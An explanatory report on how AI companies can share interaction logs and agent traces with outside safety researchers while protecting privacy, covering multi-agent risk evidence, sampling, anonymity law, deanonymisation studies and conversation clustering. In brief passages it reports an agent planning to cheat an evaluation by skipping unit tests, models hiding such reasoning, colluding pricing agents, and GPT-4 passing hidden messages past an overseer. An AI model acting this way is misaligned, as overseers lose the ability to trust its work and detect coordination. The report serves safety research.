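# Privacy-preserving methods for sharing production AI interaction data with outside safety researchers

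## What interaction records contain and what multi-agent risk research needs from them

Companies that offer AI systems keep records of how people and programs use them. Records of real use of a deployed system, as opposed to tests, are called production data. Safety researchers at universities, non-profit organisations and government institutes want to study some of this data because a test covers only what its designers thought to try. But the data includes things users said in confidence, business customers' trade secrets, and the AI companies' own confidential information.

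Privacy-preserving methods are meant to let outsiders learn from such records without exposing the people or companies behind them. A company can release counts of similar conversations, add random noise to its statistics, publish artificial records that resemble the real ones, run researchers' queries for them, or give researchers access to a controlled environment that the records never leave. How much each method helps the study of AI agents depends on whether it protects people and trade secrets, and whether it preserves the record of which agents interacted, in what order and through what channel. The interaction record matters because some harms arise only between agents, and each agent's own record can look faultless.

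### What a chat record holds

The simplest interaction record is a chat between one person and one model. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *WildChat*, gave the public free access to ChatGPT in exchange for consent to collect the transcripts, and released a million conversations. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) lists the fields of a record in a later, larger release: the full user and assistant messages, the model, a timestamp, the number of turns, the detected language, automatic moderation results, flags for toxic and redacted text, and the country, state, request header and hashed IP address. Hashing turns each IP address into a code that is always the same for that address, so a researcher can match conversations without seeing the address itself. The logs also record when the provider created each reply and when the full reply reached WildChat's server, and *Worth the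 Wait?* (2026) uses the gap between these times to measure delay.

Omitting even a few of these fields can prevent whole kinds of study. LMSYS-Chat-1M, a comparable dataset from a public demonstration site, has the conversation text and the model's name but no timestamps or user identifiers. *RAW* (2026), which analyses both datasets, could therefore adjust for calendar date and group conversations by user only in WildChat. The hashed address identifies a person only roughly, because many people may share one network. Before treating addresses as users, *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) excluded 3,099 of them, along with 677,000 conversations, because they showed too many countries, states, languages or conversations to plausibly represent one person. Its results about individual users still come with a caution.

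### What an agent trace holds

An agent is a language model run inside software, called a scaffold, that lets it use tools and act over many steps. The full record of one agent's run is called a trace. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides a trace into inputs, an execution loop and outputs. The inputs are the task, the constraints, the available tools and any standing instructions. In the loop, the model writes a completion, often with its reasoning. The completion usually triggers a tool call, such as a web search, a shell command or a file edit, and the result goes back to the model for the next step. The loop may repeat a handful of times or thousands of times, sometimes with additional agents working in parallel. The output is whatever the agent finally submits.

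Companies are less willing to share a model's reasoning than any other part of an interaction record. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) point out that public incident databases usually lack this reasoning. They describe an OpenAI agent that wrote in its chain of thought that it planned to cheat an evaluation by skipping unit tests. They also cite the finding that training a model hard against such thoughts can lead it to hide them. Incriminating reasoning is therefore good evidence of intent, but its absence is only weak evidence that the model had no such intent.

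Engineers commonly store a run as a set of spans, each recording one operation with its start time, end time and status. *A²E* (2026) explains that all spans in a run share a trace identity and that parent–child relationships link each operation to the one that led to it. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for software logging, lists the fields for an agent in its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, which are still in development. The fields cover the agent's identifier, name and version, the conversation, the model requested and the model that answered, an identifier for each response, and token counts (a token is a short piece of text). Message text is optional and carries a warning that it is likely to contain personal data. A log that follows the defaults therefore has much of the structure that chat datasets mostly lack, but none of the text they contain.

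The table below merges invented traces from three agents. A wholesaler, the account holder, asks agent A whether to pay a supplier's invoice for €14,200, but the wholesaler owes only €12,400. Agent A delegates the checking to agents B and C.

| Event | Time | Agent | Operation | Parent | Channel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 09:00:00 | A | Receives the task | none | Prompt |
| 2 | 09:00:04 | A | Asks B to work out the debt from the contract | 1 | Direct message |
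| 3 | 09:00:05 | A | Asks C to work out the debt from the delivery notes | 1 | Direct message |
| 4 | 09:00:31 | B | Opens the contract and misreads a price | 2 | Document store |
| 5 | 09:00:52 | B | Writes "€14,200 owed" | 2 | Shared notes file |
| 6 | 09:01:10 | C | Reads B's figure | 3 | Shared notes file |
| 7 | 09:01:26 | C | Reports €14,200 to A | 3 | Direct message |
| 8 | 09:01:30 | B | Reports €14,200 to A | 2 | Direct message |
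| 9 | 09:01:41 | A | Pays, reasoning that two separate checks agree | 1 | Payment tool |

A's own trace contains two matching answers and a sensible decision. Event 6, in C's trace, is the only sign that the checks were not separate.

Real agents work in this way too. *GH-AWTrace* (2026), a collection of logs from automated workflows on the code-hosting site GitHub, includes a code review in which an agent dispatched three reviewers at once. One never responded, and the agent went ahead with the findings the other two agreed on. Their agreement is stronger evidence if neither had seen the other's work. The task statements in these logs are the agent's own output and do not replace the full prompt.

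### What multi-agent risk means, and what would count as evidence

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) classifies failures by the agents' goals and by whether cooperation is desirable. Miscoordination occurs when agents with the same goal fail to cooperate, and conflict occurs when agents with different goals fail to cooperate. Collusion occurs when agents cooperate but should not, as when competitors in a market do. The report separately describes mechanisms that lead to failures. One of these, the spread of errors through a network, is important enough for data sharing to be considered alongside the three failure types.

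Agents that are each competent can still miscoordinate. Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an older model, on the American convention of pulling right for an ambulance, and another on an Indian convention of pulling left. Together the two failed to clear the road in 31 of 40 simulations, while copies without this training failed in 2 of 40. The comparison shows that the failures came from the clash of conventions rather than from the models' general driving ability. Production data comes without such a comparison, so a researcher has to establish from the instructions that the agents shared a goal, and from their actions that each did something reasonable which the other's action spoiled. The failure was not miscoordination if one agent simply hit a broken tool, or if the agents were working for people who wanted different things.

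Hammond and colleagues define conflict as any outcome, among agents with partly different aims, that could have been better for one without being worse for another. They cite GovSim, a benchmark in which 15 language models managed fisheries, pastures and pollution. Even the most advanced models sustained the shared resource only 54% of the time. When one agent began to take too much, others often took more in response. Researchers need the order of the catches to tell whether retaliation or greed on all sides emptied a lake. Evidence that no better outcome was available would refute the claim that there was a conflict.

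Collusion is harder to establish, because agents can act alike without cooperating. After German petrol stations adopted pricing algorithms in 2017, margins rose by 28% in places with two competitors, and Hammond and colleagues read this as a strong sign of collusion. They also note that two decisions can become correlated through communication or through a common cause. Agents that run on the same model and receive the same cost data already have a common cause. Researchers therefore look for a channel between the agents, which may just be access to each other's prices, and check whether each agent's prices move after the other's once shared inputs are accounted for. If agents that can't observe each other set prices in the same way, the case for collusion is much weaker. When agents exchange text, researchers may need the exact wording, because a summary or paraphrase could remove evidence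 of hidden messages. In one experiment that the report cites, GPT-4 got hidden messages past an overseer 26% of the time through small changes in word choice.

Errors spread when one agent's output becomes another's input. Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles and tested after each round how many factual questions it could still answer from the text. The share fell from about 96% at the start to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. A widespread error may again come from a shared model instead, since a flaw in one model can produce the same mistake in a hundred agents that have no contact with each other. To show that an error spread between agents, researchers therefore need evidence that agents saw the error before making it, and that similar agents that never saw it made it less often. An agent that makes the error before seeing it is evidence against spread.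 In the invented trace, C read B's figure sixteen seconds before repeating it, which fits spread, but C might have misread the delivery notes the same way on its own. To settle this, researchers would need runs of C on similar tasks without the notes file.

### The five features of interaction structure

Testing these claims requires five kinds of information: links, order, shared channels, ownership and content. Together they make up a record's interaction structure.

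Links show which agents exchanged something and in what direction. Together they form an interaction graph, in which each agent is a node and each exchange is an edge. A researcher can use this graph to identify the clusters of agents and the central nodes that Hammond and colleagues want monitored. The parent field in a log supplies only part of the graph. In the invented trace, it records the delegations from A to B and from A to C but misses the sideways link from B to C, which caused the damage.

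Recovering sideways links from a real log is laborious. In *Transect*, Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) studied a test run in which an agent built on Claude Opus 4.7 had to write a machine-learning paper and launched sub-agents 79 times to do it. To find out which agents had used others' work, they matched each file read with an earlier write to the same file by another separately logged session. This produced 922 access records across 131 sessions, 346 of which linked one delegated sub-agent to another. Only someone with the file paths and the logs of both sessions can recover those links.

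The order of events is often enough to study exposure and retaliation, but a claim that two pricing agents react within seconds requires clock times. Pilditch and colleagues warn that their timeline follows the order of the source files and does not measure elapsed time. Rounding every timestamp to the day, a common privacy measure, would erase the order of the nine events in the invented trace unless the company also released sequence numbers.

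Agents can influence one another without exchanging messages, through shared channels such as files, message boards, code repositories and markets, where one agent leaves something and another finds it. In the *Transect* run, two thirds of the access records were for files in the manuscript folder, and 102 of them were for a single draft section. A record that keeps direct messages but drops file names would not show this pattern.

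Ownership here means which account holder each agent acts for; Hammond and colleagues call this account holder the "principal". Researchers need this information to interpret an exchange. For example, two agents that settle on one price may be colluding if they act for rival retailers, but are carrying out the retailer's policy if they act for the same one. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) also counts the sharing of sensitive information across contexts that should stay isolated as a multi-agent risk. When each context belongs to a different customer, nobody can recognise such a leak without knowing whose contexts they are. Researchers rarely need the account holders' names, because a consistent pseudonym is usually enough to show whether two agents have the same account holder.

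Content is what passed along the link, and it can be recorded verbatim, as a summary or as a label. A study of hidden messages needs the exact words, whereas a study of stalled delegations might need only the labels "request", "answer" and "no answer". Nearly any claim about cause requires some content, because a record that an agent read something does not prove that the agent used it. Pilditch and colleagues could not assign a purpose to 558 of their 922 access records. To trace contributions further, they would want the log to include read results and file versions.

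### Why random sampling breaks the links

Companies will seldom hand over every trace, and a random sample is the obvious economy. For a question about single conversations it works well. Links are another matter. Suppose a company keeps each trace with probability p, independently of the rest. A link survives with both its ends only if the company keeps two particular traces, which has probability p × p, or p². For a group of three agents the probability is p³. With p = 2.5%:

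- a single trace survives with probability 2.5%;
- a link between two agents survives with probability 0.025² = 0.0625%;
- a group of three survives with probability 0.025³, or about 0.0016%.

Out of a million episodes like the invoice case, the sample would contain at least one trace from about 73,000 and all three traces from about 16. The same rate would keep three or four of the 131 sessions in the *Transect* run and, on average, fewer than one of its 922 access records.

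One trace often contains half of a link, because A's trace includes the answers that A received, and the chance of keeping at least one end is about 4.9%. That may be enough for counting messages, but it does not show what the other agent had read beforehand, which was the question in the invoice case. A researcher can also estimate the total number of links by dividing the surviving number by p², and with many millions of links the estimate may be reasonably accurate. This calculation does not recover chains or rare patterns. A larger sample helps slowly, since a company would have to release 79% of its traces to keep half of all three-agent groups.

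The company can keep related traces together by sampling whole episodes instead of individual traces. If it draws each episode with probability 2.5% and keeps every trace in it, a group of three traces from one episode has a 2.5% chance of being included in full. That is 1,600 times the chance under trace sampling, for the same average volume of data. The sample is less varied, however, because the million invoice cases now yield 25,000 complete episodes instead of fragments of 73,000. A complete episode also reveals more about its account holder than a single trace would.

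Sampling by shared channel suits agents that belong to different account holders and never share an episode. The company selects channels, such as files, boards or repositories, at random and keeps every trace that touched one of them. This preserves all links through the selected channels but may lose links through others. It also overrepresents agents that use many channels. An agent that uses 20 channels has about a 40% chance of appearing in a 2.5% sample, so the researcher has to weight agents to correct for their chance of selection, which requires the company to disclose how many channels each agent used. Both designs depend on episode or channel identifiers that exist before anyone draws the sample.

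### When two companies hold the two sides

The example so far assumes that one company holds all three traces. Suppose instead that C works for the supplier and runs on another company's model, and that the notes file sits in a workspace open to both firms. A's provider has the request to C, C's answer, and B's write to the file. C's provider has a request from a caller it may not be able to identify, C's reading of the file, and C's answer. Neither provider can connect B's write with C's reading, so neither one's record shows that anything went wrong between the agents.

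There may also be a gap between a provider's records and those of its own customer. Kirgis and colleagues observe that an agent's inputs come partly from the scaffold and partly from the model provider, so it can be difficult to reconstruct exactly what input the agent received. If the tools run on the customer's machines, the provider receives the model's tool call and whatever result the customer's software sends back. Any record of what happened to a file between those two steps would be in the customer's logs.

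Existing log fields help somewhat. OpenTelemetry recommends marking calls to a remote agent differently from calls within one process, which at least shows where a company's view ends. But agent and conversation identifiers appear only where the software has them, and the field for the provider's name may be wrong, since many services forward requests to models that other companies run. Nothing in the conventions makes two companies give the same exchange the same number. To join the sides, both would have to log:

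- an episode identifier that the first agent's software creates and every later agent passes on, whoever runs it;
- a message identifier that the sender assigns and the receiver stores;
- an agent identifier that includes the name of the company that issued it, so that two agents with the same number do not merge;
- an identifier for each shared channel and, for a file, its version;
- a pseudonym for the account holder that both companies derive in the same way.

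Researchers can order events by timestamp without a separate identifier, but the companies' clocks may differ by more than the few seconds that matter. Matched messages help because a message cannot arrive before it is sent, so enough exchanges in both directions narrow the possible difference between the clocks. Without message identifiers, researchers could match messages by comparing hashes of their text, but this fails if one side's software adds or trims a line, and a message like "yes" matches thousands of others.

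The fields used to join the two companies' records also let whoever receives both sets follow one account holder across the companies and learn more about that customer than either company knew.

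## Deciding what must be protected, and from whom

The harm such tracking could do depends on who receives the records, what else they know and what the records contain. A threat model is a written description of the harms a release could cause, who might cause them, what information and access they have, and what would count as a successful attack. A company should write one before choosing a method, because a method that prevents one harm may not prevent another. For example, adding random noise to a count hides whether any one person is included in it, but doesn't remove a password from a message.

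### Anthropic's threat model

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published a threat model in August 2026 for a pilot in which three outside research groups studied how people use Claude. The groups never saw conversations. They received descriptions and tallies from Anthropic Insights, a tool that has Claude read conversations and sort them into clusters. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) lists four harms:

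- Identity linkage connects an identifiable person with their use of Claude, or with something they discussed with it, such as a bankruptcy.
- Attribute disclosure reveals a sensitive fact about an identifiable person, such as a serious illness, even if the data never states it.
- Small-group disclosure attaches a fact to the members of a small, recognisable group, such as one local congregation.
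- Organisational disclosure connects an identifiable organisation with something it has not made public, such as a planned product. Anthropic regards this as a matter of commercial confidentiality, but includes it.

Anthropic does not count it as a privacy harm to reveal facts about very large groups, such as the fact that some Claude users are job hunting, because nobody can show that a particular person is among them. It also excludes findings that make Claude look bad, since a company could otherwise withhold an embarrassing result and call it privacy protection. Working out a suppressed count by subtraction matters only if it leads to one of the four harms.

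Anthropic treats no part of the method as secret and assumes the adversary knows everything published about a study, including the questions, the number of conversations and the length of the sampling period. The adversary can also use anything the public could reasonably obtain, such as news archives, social media, public records, chat datasets like WildChat and their own conversations with Claude. Anthropic also assumes they have the most capable AI models and some money to run them. The testers at Imperial College London who tried and failed to break the pilot's release had $1,000 in Claude credits and an offer of more.

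An attack can succeed without singling anyone out. Anthropic compares two cases in which an adversary narrows a cluster down to twenty real people. The harm is slight if the cluster is about liking swimming, but much greater if it is about wanting to end a relationship. Anthropic therefore sets no fixed number as the threshold for a successful attack, since it depends on how sensitive the topic is.

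The adversary in this model is an outsider who sees only the published clusters. Anthropic also considered someone who plants conversations to push a target's conversations into a small, revealing cluster. That person would not know the study's question or dates in advance, and the planted text would have to be picked in random sampling and then pass review. A malicious researcher could try to shape the questions, but never runs the tool or sees a conversation.

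These arguments are reasonable for clusters, but several fail for traces. A researcher who works on traces sees the records. Anthropic also relies on each study having its own random sample and time period, and would revisit this point if it ever supported longitudinal research. A dataset that keeps whole episodes together and gives each account holder a lasting pseudonym would allow something close to longitudinal research.

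### The legal tests it borrows

Anthropic wants the data it releases to be anonymous, and it took its tests for anonymity from two regulators. The criteria come from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities. The EDPB adopted its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* as a draft in July 2026, with public consultation ending on 30 October, according to the law firm SKW Schwarz. The definition of anonymous matters because the GDPR, the EU's main data protection law, does not apply to anonymous data.

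For the EDPB, identifying a person means distinguishing them from others in a given context, so that someone could treat them differently. This doesn't require a name. If many people on a street are wearing black suits and many are walking dogs, but only one is doing both, that description identifies them. A dataset is anonymous if it meets three criteria:

- No record isolation: the data contain no combination of attributes that is unique to one individual.
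- No linkage: nobody can match a record, with certainty or high likelihood, to a record of the same individual in another dataset. This is the wording of the law firm William Fry.
- No inference: the data support no conclusion that is both specific, meaning about one identifiable person, and meaningful. A meaningful conclusion could affect that person's rights or interests, relies on the data and could not come from general knowledge.

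The invoice case from the previous section would fail all three, even without names. Suppose the wholesaler is a sole trader, since the GDPR protects people and not companies. A payment of €14,200 at 09:01:41 is probably unique, which isolates the record. The supplier's ledger shows the same payment, which allows linkage. The supplier can then infer that this customer pays based on what an agent says, and might overcharge again.

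The EDPB suggests testing whether an inference depends on someone's data by producing the release twice, once with that person's records and once without. The inference relies on their data if it follows only from the version that includes them, and is general knowledge if it follows from both. For example, someone who reads that green is a popular colour may guess that Connor likes green, but has learned nothing from Connor's records.

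The EDPB defines a record as everything in the data that the holder knows to relate to the same individual. This creates a difficulty for multi-agent research, because the consistent pseudonyms that show ownership merge all of a person's traces into one record, and a longer record is more likely to be unique.

Data that fails a criterion may still be anonymous, because the same data can be anonymous for one holder and personal for another. The EDPB gives the example of a hospital that sends extracts from patient records to an independent research institute. If the institute decides for itself how to use the extracts, the test is whether the institute can identify the patients. But if an agency analyses customer records on a retailer's behalf, the records are personal data for the agency too, because the retailer can identify the customers. Independent researchers are therefore more likely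 than contractors to hold anonymous data. They lose this advantage if they are reasonably likely to pass the data to someone who may be able to identify the people in it.

The EDPB does not treat a contractual ban on re-identification as a legal prohibition, and accepts contracts only as a complement to technical measures. It warns against relying on a recipient's lack of motive, which is hard to prove and may change. It also expects AI agents to make attacks cheaper and faster. The chance of identification must be insignificant in practice, though it doesn't have to be zero.

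Anthropic models its adversary on the "motivated intruder" described by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator. According to the law firm Boyes Turner, this intruder is reasonably competent, has access to resources such as the internet, and investigates, for example by asking people who know the individual. In *How do we ensure anonymisation is effective?*, the ICO recommends the motivated intruder test as a starting point. It says companies may ignore purely hypothetical risks but should consider hackers and rogue employees, and should use stronger techniques for public release than for controlled release to known recipients. An advantage of the test is that a company can run it, by giving the data to capable people and asking them to try to identify individuals. If they fail, someone with more skill, a larger budget or newer tools might still succeed.

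### Why deleting names fails

Companies and researchers commonly prepare text for release by masking names, email addresses and other direct identifiers. The remaining text can still point to one person, because few people share the same combination of ordinary details. If three unrelated details each fit one person in a thousand, the expected number of people in a country of 330 million who fit all three is about 0.3. Related details rule out fewer people, but it still doesn't take many to leave only one person. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson et al., 2026) cites Latanya Sweeney's finding that postcode, birth date and gender are enough to single out 87% of Americans.

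The best-known failure was in 2006, when the internet company AOL published about 20 million search queries from some 650,000 users. AOL had replaced each user's name with a number, but the number stayed the same for three months, so anyone could see all of a user's searches together. Reporters at the *New York Times* studied the searches of one user, who had looked for landscapers in a small town in Georgia and for several people with the same surname. They used these searches to identify a 62-year-old woman, who confirmed that the searches were hers.

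Language models can now do most of the work of identifying people from redacted transcripts. In December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 partly redacted interviews in which an AI interviewer asked professionals about their use of AI. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, tried to identify the 125 scientists among them. One model picked out the 24 interviews that mentioned published work. An agent with web search then looked for matching publications and rated its confidence in each, and Li repeated the search until no new match got the highest rating. Seven interviews had a match with that rating, and Li confirmed six by comparing the interviews with the publications. Each attempt cost less than $0.50 and took about four minutes. Matching an interview to a paper with several authors only narrows down who the scientist could be, but some of the matches were theses, which have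 a single author. Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts, and that it regarded the redaction as "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard".

Li had no list of true identities to check the matches against. Lermen and colleagues built one from 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. They summarised each user's posts, removed direct identifiers and gave the result to an agent with web search. The agent identified 226 people correctly and 25 incorrectly, and mostly abstained on the rest, at a cost of $1 to $4 per profile. Each incorrect match attributes a stranger's words to someone who never wrote them. The 67% success rate would probably be lower for people trying to stay anonymous, since these users had publicly linked their profiles. Lermen and colleagues expect the rate of wrong guesses to generalise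 better, since a cautious attacker can abstain on hard cases.

They also built a system for searching large pools of candidates. It extracts identifying details from posts, finds similar profiles and has a model compare the best few. When linking Hacker News accounts to LinkedIn profiles, it found 45.1% of the true matches, and 99% of the matches it reported were correct. A method adapted from older attacks on structured data found 0.1% at the same accuracy.

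Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, measured how much masking names helps. They generated 822 artificial interviews from public facts about real people, so they knew whom each one described. They tested masking on 143 interviews that at least one of twelve model configurations had already identified. Masking changed only 0.42% of the characters and lowered the average identification rate from 75% to 62%. At least one configuration still identified the person in 85% of the interviews. Most of the clues were in ordinary phrases, such as a job description together with a project and a span of time. These figures apply to people the models could already identify. Among all 1,250 real interviews, Wen and Li verified 43 matches, or 3.4%.

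Rewriting interviews more thoroughly protects people better than standard masking. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (Li, Wen and Li, 2026) studies 53 of Anthropic's interviews that an agent had traced to a person or a small group. After standard masking, three attacking models still identified between 26 and 40 of them. When a language model searched for revealing details and replaced them, the attackers identified between zero and seven. The rewritten interviews kept about three quarters of the information the researchers had listed as useful for analysis.

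For agent records, though, the missing quarter could be the important part. Rewriting could erase a hidden message, and if it changes a file name in one trace but not in another, it breaks the link between the agents that used the file.

### Twenty million ChatGPT logs

A court has accepted de-identification on a far larger scale. The *New York Times*, other news organisations and several authors are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement. According to Lee's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026), the news organisations asked for 120 million ChatGPT logs, and OpenAI offered 20 million, which it said was 0.5% of its logs. In October 2025, OpenAI proposed instead to run a keyword search and hand over only conversations that involved the plaintiffs' works. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang rejected this proposal in November, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her decision on 5 January 2026.

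Each log is a whole conversation. According to *Un juge fédéral de New York a confirmé une ordonnance obligeant OpenAI*, a French news report, OpenAI said that handing over whole conversations rather than single exchanges was like eavesdropping on an entire private discussion rather than a five-second snippet. Judge Stein called users' privacy interests "sincere", but found three safeguards adequate: reducing the sample to 20 million logs, removing personally identifying information, and limiting what the parties may do with the logs through a protective order.

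The ruling allowed a transfer to parties under a court's control, so it doesn't show that de-identified logs are safe to publish. Limiting the sample size protected the users left out, but did little for those whose conversations were included. Wang rejected the keyword search because she found that conversations without the plaintiffs' works were still relevant, as they showed what ChatGPT produces across ordinary use. Safety researchers need an unselected sample for a similar reason, since they cannot tell from a collection of suspicious cases how common such cases are.

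After the ruling, in July 2026, the news organisations asked for sanctions, accusing OpenAI of deleting conversation logs and concealing search tools for two years (Law360, *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*). They also allege that OpenAI made the data it handed over unfit for analysis, according to a Russian news report (Darth Sahara, *OpenAI оказалась под угрозой жёстких санкций из-за сокрытия улик*, 2026). In early November the publishers were still waiting for a decision on summary judgment, which could settle the copyright claims without a trial (Rijo, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, 2026).

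### How links identify people without any text

A company could go further by deleting all the text and replacing every agent and account holder with a random number. This would leave only the interaction graph. Someone who knows part of the same network from another source can try to match it to the graph. Such sources are common, since suppliers know their customers, companies list partners on their websites, and public code repositories show who works with whom.

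The adversary starts with a few nodes they can already recognise, perhaps because these have an unusual number of links, and looks at how other nodes connect to them. With 100 known nodes, a node can be linked to exactly five of them in about 75 million ways. If a million other nodes each had five such links, spread at random, the chance that any of them had the same five as a particular target would be about 1.3%. In real networks, links cluster around popular nodes, so more nodes share the same set of known neighbours. Each newly recognised node helps the adversary recognise its neighbours in turn.

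In *De-anonymizing Social Networks* (2009), Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov matched an anonymous graph of Twitter users with the graph of Flickr, a photo-sharing site, using only the pattern of links. They re-identified a third of the users who verifiably had accounts on both sites, with an error rate of 12%.

Account holders are easier to recognise than agents that exist for a single run. A single-run agent has few links, and thousands of others have a similar pattern, whereas an account holder persists across runs and the ownership field combines all its agents' links into one node. A company that releases the ownership field with the same pseudonyms across many episodes therefore exposes its customers more than one that uses fresh pseudonyms for each episode. Fresh pseudonyms still show which agents within an episode have the same account holder, but they prevent researchers from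 finding a pair of firms whose agents collude week after week.

Times identify people too. Lermen and colleagues cite the finding that four points in space and time single out 95% of people in mobile phone data. Payments and messages with exact clock times could be just as revealing, especially to the other party. Before a release, an adversary could have five agents message one another in an unusual pattern and then contact a target. If the release included those agents, the adversary could search the graph for the pattern and see the target's other links. Anthropic had good reason to consider planted conversations an impractical attack on clusters, but that reasoning doesn't apply to a released graph.

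### Three kinds of secret

Interaction records contain personal facts, business customers' secrets and the AI company's own secrets. The table below compares the three using the invoice case, with some invented details.

| Kind of secret | Example | Who might want it | What is left without names |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Users' personal facts | The bookkeeper mentions her illness to agent A | An employer or acquaintance | Details that may still point to her |
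| Business customers' code and plans | The price in the supplier's contract | A rival supplier | The price |
| The AI company's methods | Agent A's raw reasoning text | A rival AI company | All of the reasoning |

The legal tests of anonymity cover only the first row. A dataset could meet all three EDPB criteria and still reveal a company's unannounced product, which is why Anthropic lists organisational disclosure separately. Its pilot left out data from Team and Enterprise customers, and from API customers, who build Claude into their own software. The pilot therefore provides little evidence of how well its safeguards would protect business secrets. Much of the multi-agent activity that researchers want to study is likely to be in business accounts.

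An AI company has reason to protect its models' raw reasoning text from competitors, who could use it to train their own models, so even researchers who may read the text can face limits on quoting it. The company also has reason to protect descriptions of how someone got around a safeguard, because they can help others do the same. In the pilot, Anthropic kept the right to review results for its own confidential information and for material that would help people break its usage policies. It released most descriptions of misuse, but redacted those that explained how users had evaded its safeguards. This lets researchers study what people attempted, but not why the safeguards failed. A company that can label anything confidential can also hide its mistakes, so the threat model should list in advance which facts about the company's systems are secret.

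### What agent traces add

An agent's trace contains what the user chose to type, as a chat does, but also whatever the agent came across. An agent that installs software may print an access key in its log, and anyone who finds the key may be able to open the account and read far more than the trace. Software can recognise keys that have a fixed format but may miss a password in the middle of a sentence. The owner can cancel a leaked key but not a leaked medical fact.

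File paths are harder to handle because researchers need them to match agents that used the same file. A path such as "/home/jmeyer/northwind-merger/offer.docx" reveals a username and a business plan. The company can hide both and still allow matching by replacing each path with a unique code that stays the same in every trace. An ordinary hash is a poor choice because anyone can hash a list of likely paths and look for matches. Hashed IPv4 addresses are also vulnerable, since an attacker can try all of the roughly 4.3 billion possible values. A keyed hash prevents this guessing by mixing in a secret value, which the company must keep out of the release.

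Agents also read messages from people who have never used the AI service. A supplier who emails an invoice to a wholesaler may not know that the wholesaler's agent will read it. The wholesaler can agree to share its own words but cannot agree on the supplier's behalf. Rules that count accounts do not protect these third parties either. A company that released only facts found in at least 100 accounts could still expose a landlord who had received messages from 100 tenants' agents.

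### Records that the company does not have

A company can share only the data it keeps. Under zero data retention, an arrangement for eligible business customers, OpenAI does not keep prompts or responses after processing a request, so it cannot share them for a later study under any privacy method.

Safety monitoring has given companies a reason to keep more data. In June 2026 Anthropic announced that it would retain all customer data from its most capable models, Mythos and Fable, for 30 days. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* quotes a risk report in which Anthropic calls this retention essential for detecting attacks that span several requests. The rule was unpopular with customers, as Anthropic had expected. A 30-day limit also restricts research, because a team that proposes a study in October cannot use July's records unless someone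 set them aside in time. Even within the 30 days, a company that keeps data to catch attackers may need a separate legal basis to use it for research. Under the EDPB's draft, anonymizing data is itself a use of personal data and needs a legal basis.

OpenAI took a different approach in August 2026, when it previewed Private Safety Processing, which looks for misuse across related interactions without letting OpenAI staff read them. As OpenAI explains in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the content stays on infrastructure that the customer controls. OpenAI was also developing an option to store the content on its own servers, encrypted with customer-controlled keys. When automated checks find a possible problem, the customer gets the full alert, but OpenAI learns only its category and severity. Customers can choose to share more, for instance to appeal a decision.

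Anthropic moved towards the same arrangement in November 2026. Metz's *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* reports that business customers must still keep prompts and responses for 30 days, but may now do so in their own cloud storage and hold the encryption keys. The cloud service runs Anthropic's software, which occasionally scans the stored data for 15 minutes at a time. If the software finds signs of an attack, it alerts the customer and Anthropic, but Anthropic cannot open the records. Metz adds that OpenAI is testing a system that would hide prompts and responses from OpenAI even while processing them.

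These systems protect customers' secrets well, but they scatter the records that multi-agent research needs. Researchers can't tell from a category and a severity level which agents interacted or in what order. When agents of two businesses interact, each business may hold its own side of the record under its own keys, even if both use the same AI company. Consumer conversations are easier for the AI company to share since, as Axios notes, OpenAI's zero-retention controls do not cover its Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans. To study agents that act for different businesses, researchers may have to ask the businesses themselves for permission before the 30 days are up.

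## Sharing aggregate clusters of conversations

A company that still holds its conversations can describe them without releasing any. It sorts them into groups, writes a short description of each group, and publishes the descriptions with the number of conversations in each group. Several AI companies have built tools for this. The best documented is Anthropic Insights, originally called Clio, which *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) first described.

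### How the clustering works

Suppose a bookkeeper asks Claude whether to pay a supplier's invoice. A separate instance of Claude reads the conversation and answers a fixed set of questions, which Anthropic calls facets, such as what task the user wanted done. A program can answer some facets, such as the number of turns, without a model. For open questions, Claude is instructed to answer in at most two sentences and to leave out names, places and all other proper nouns. If Claude follows these instructions, it might summarize the bookkeeper's conversation as "The user asked whether to pay an invoice", which omits the supplier's name.

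A separate model then turns each answer into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers that acts as a position in space. Answers with similar meanings get nearby positions. An algorithm called k-means divides these positions into k clusters. It starts with k centre points, assigns every answer to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its cluster, and repeats until the clusters stop changing. It tries to make this total as small as possible:

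Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − μ₍ᵢ₎‖²

Here xᵢ is the position of answer i, and μ₍ᵢ₎ is the centre of the cluster that contains it. Analysts choose k to suit the sample size, and k can be in the many thousands.

The tool drops any cluster with too few conversations or too few separate accounts. It needs both minimums because one person can have a hundred conversations about the same thing. For each remaining cluster, Claude reads 50 randomly chosen answers from the cluster and the 50 answers outside it that are closest to its centre. Claude then writes a name and a two-sentence description that fit the first group but not the second, again without private details. At this stage Claude sees only the short answers, not the conversations.

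A model then rates each description for privacy on a scale from 1 to 5. A 1 means the text could single out an individual, a 3 means it might narrow the field to a few thousand people, and a 5 means it contains no identifying details. The tool removes clusters that score below 3.

A large study can still have thousands of clusters, so Claude arranges them in a hierarchy. The tool takes about 40 related clusters at a time, and Claude proposes broader categories for them. Claude then merges duplicate proposals, assigns each cluster to the category that fits best, and renames each category to match the clusters assigned to it. The process repeats until the top level is short enough to browse.

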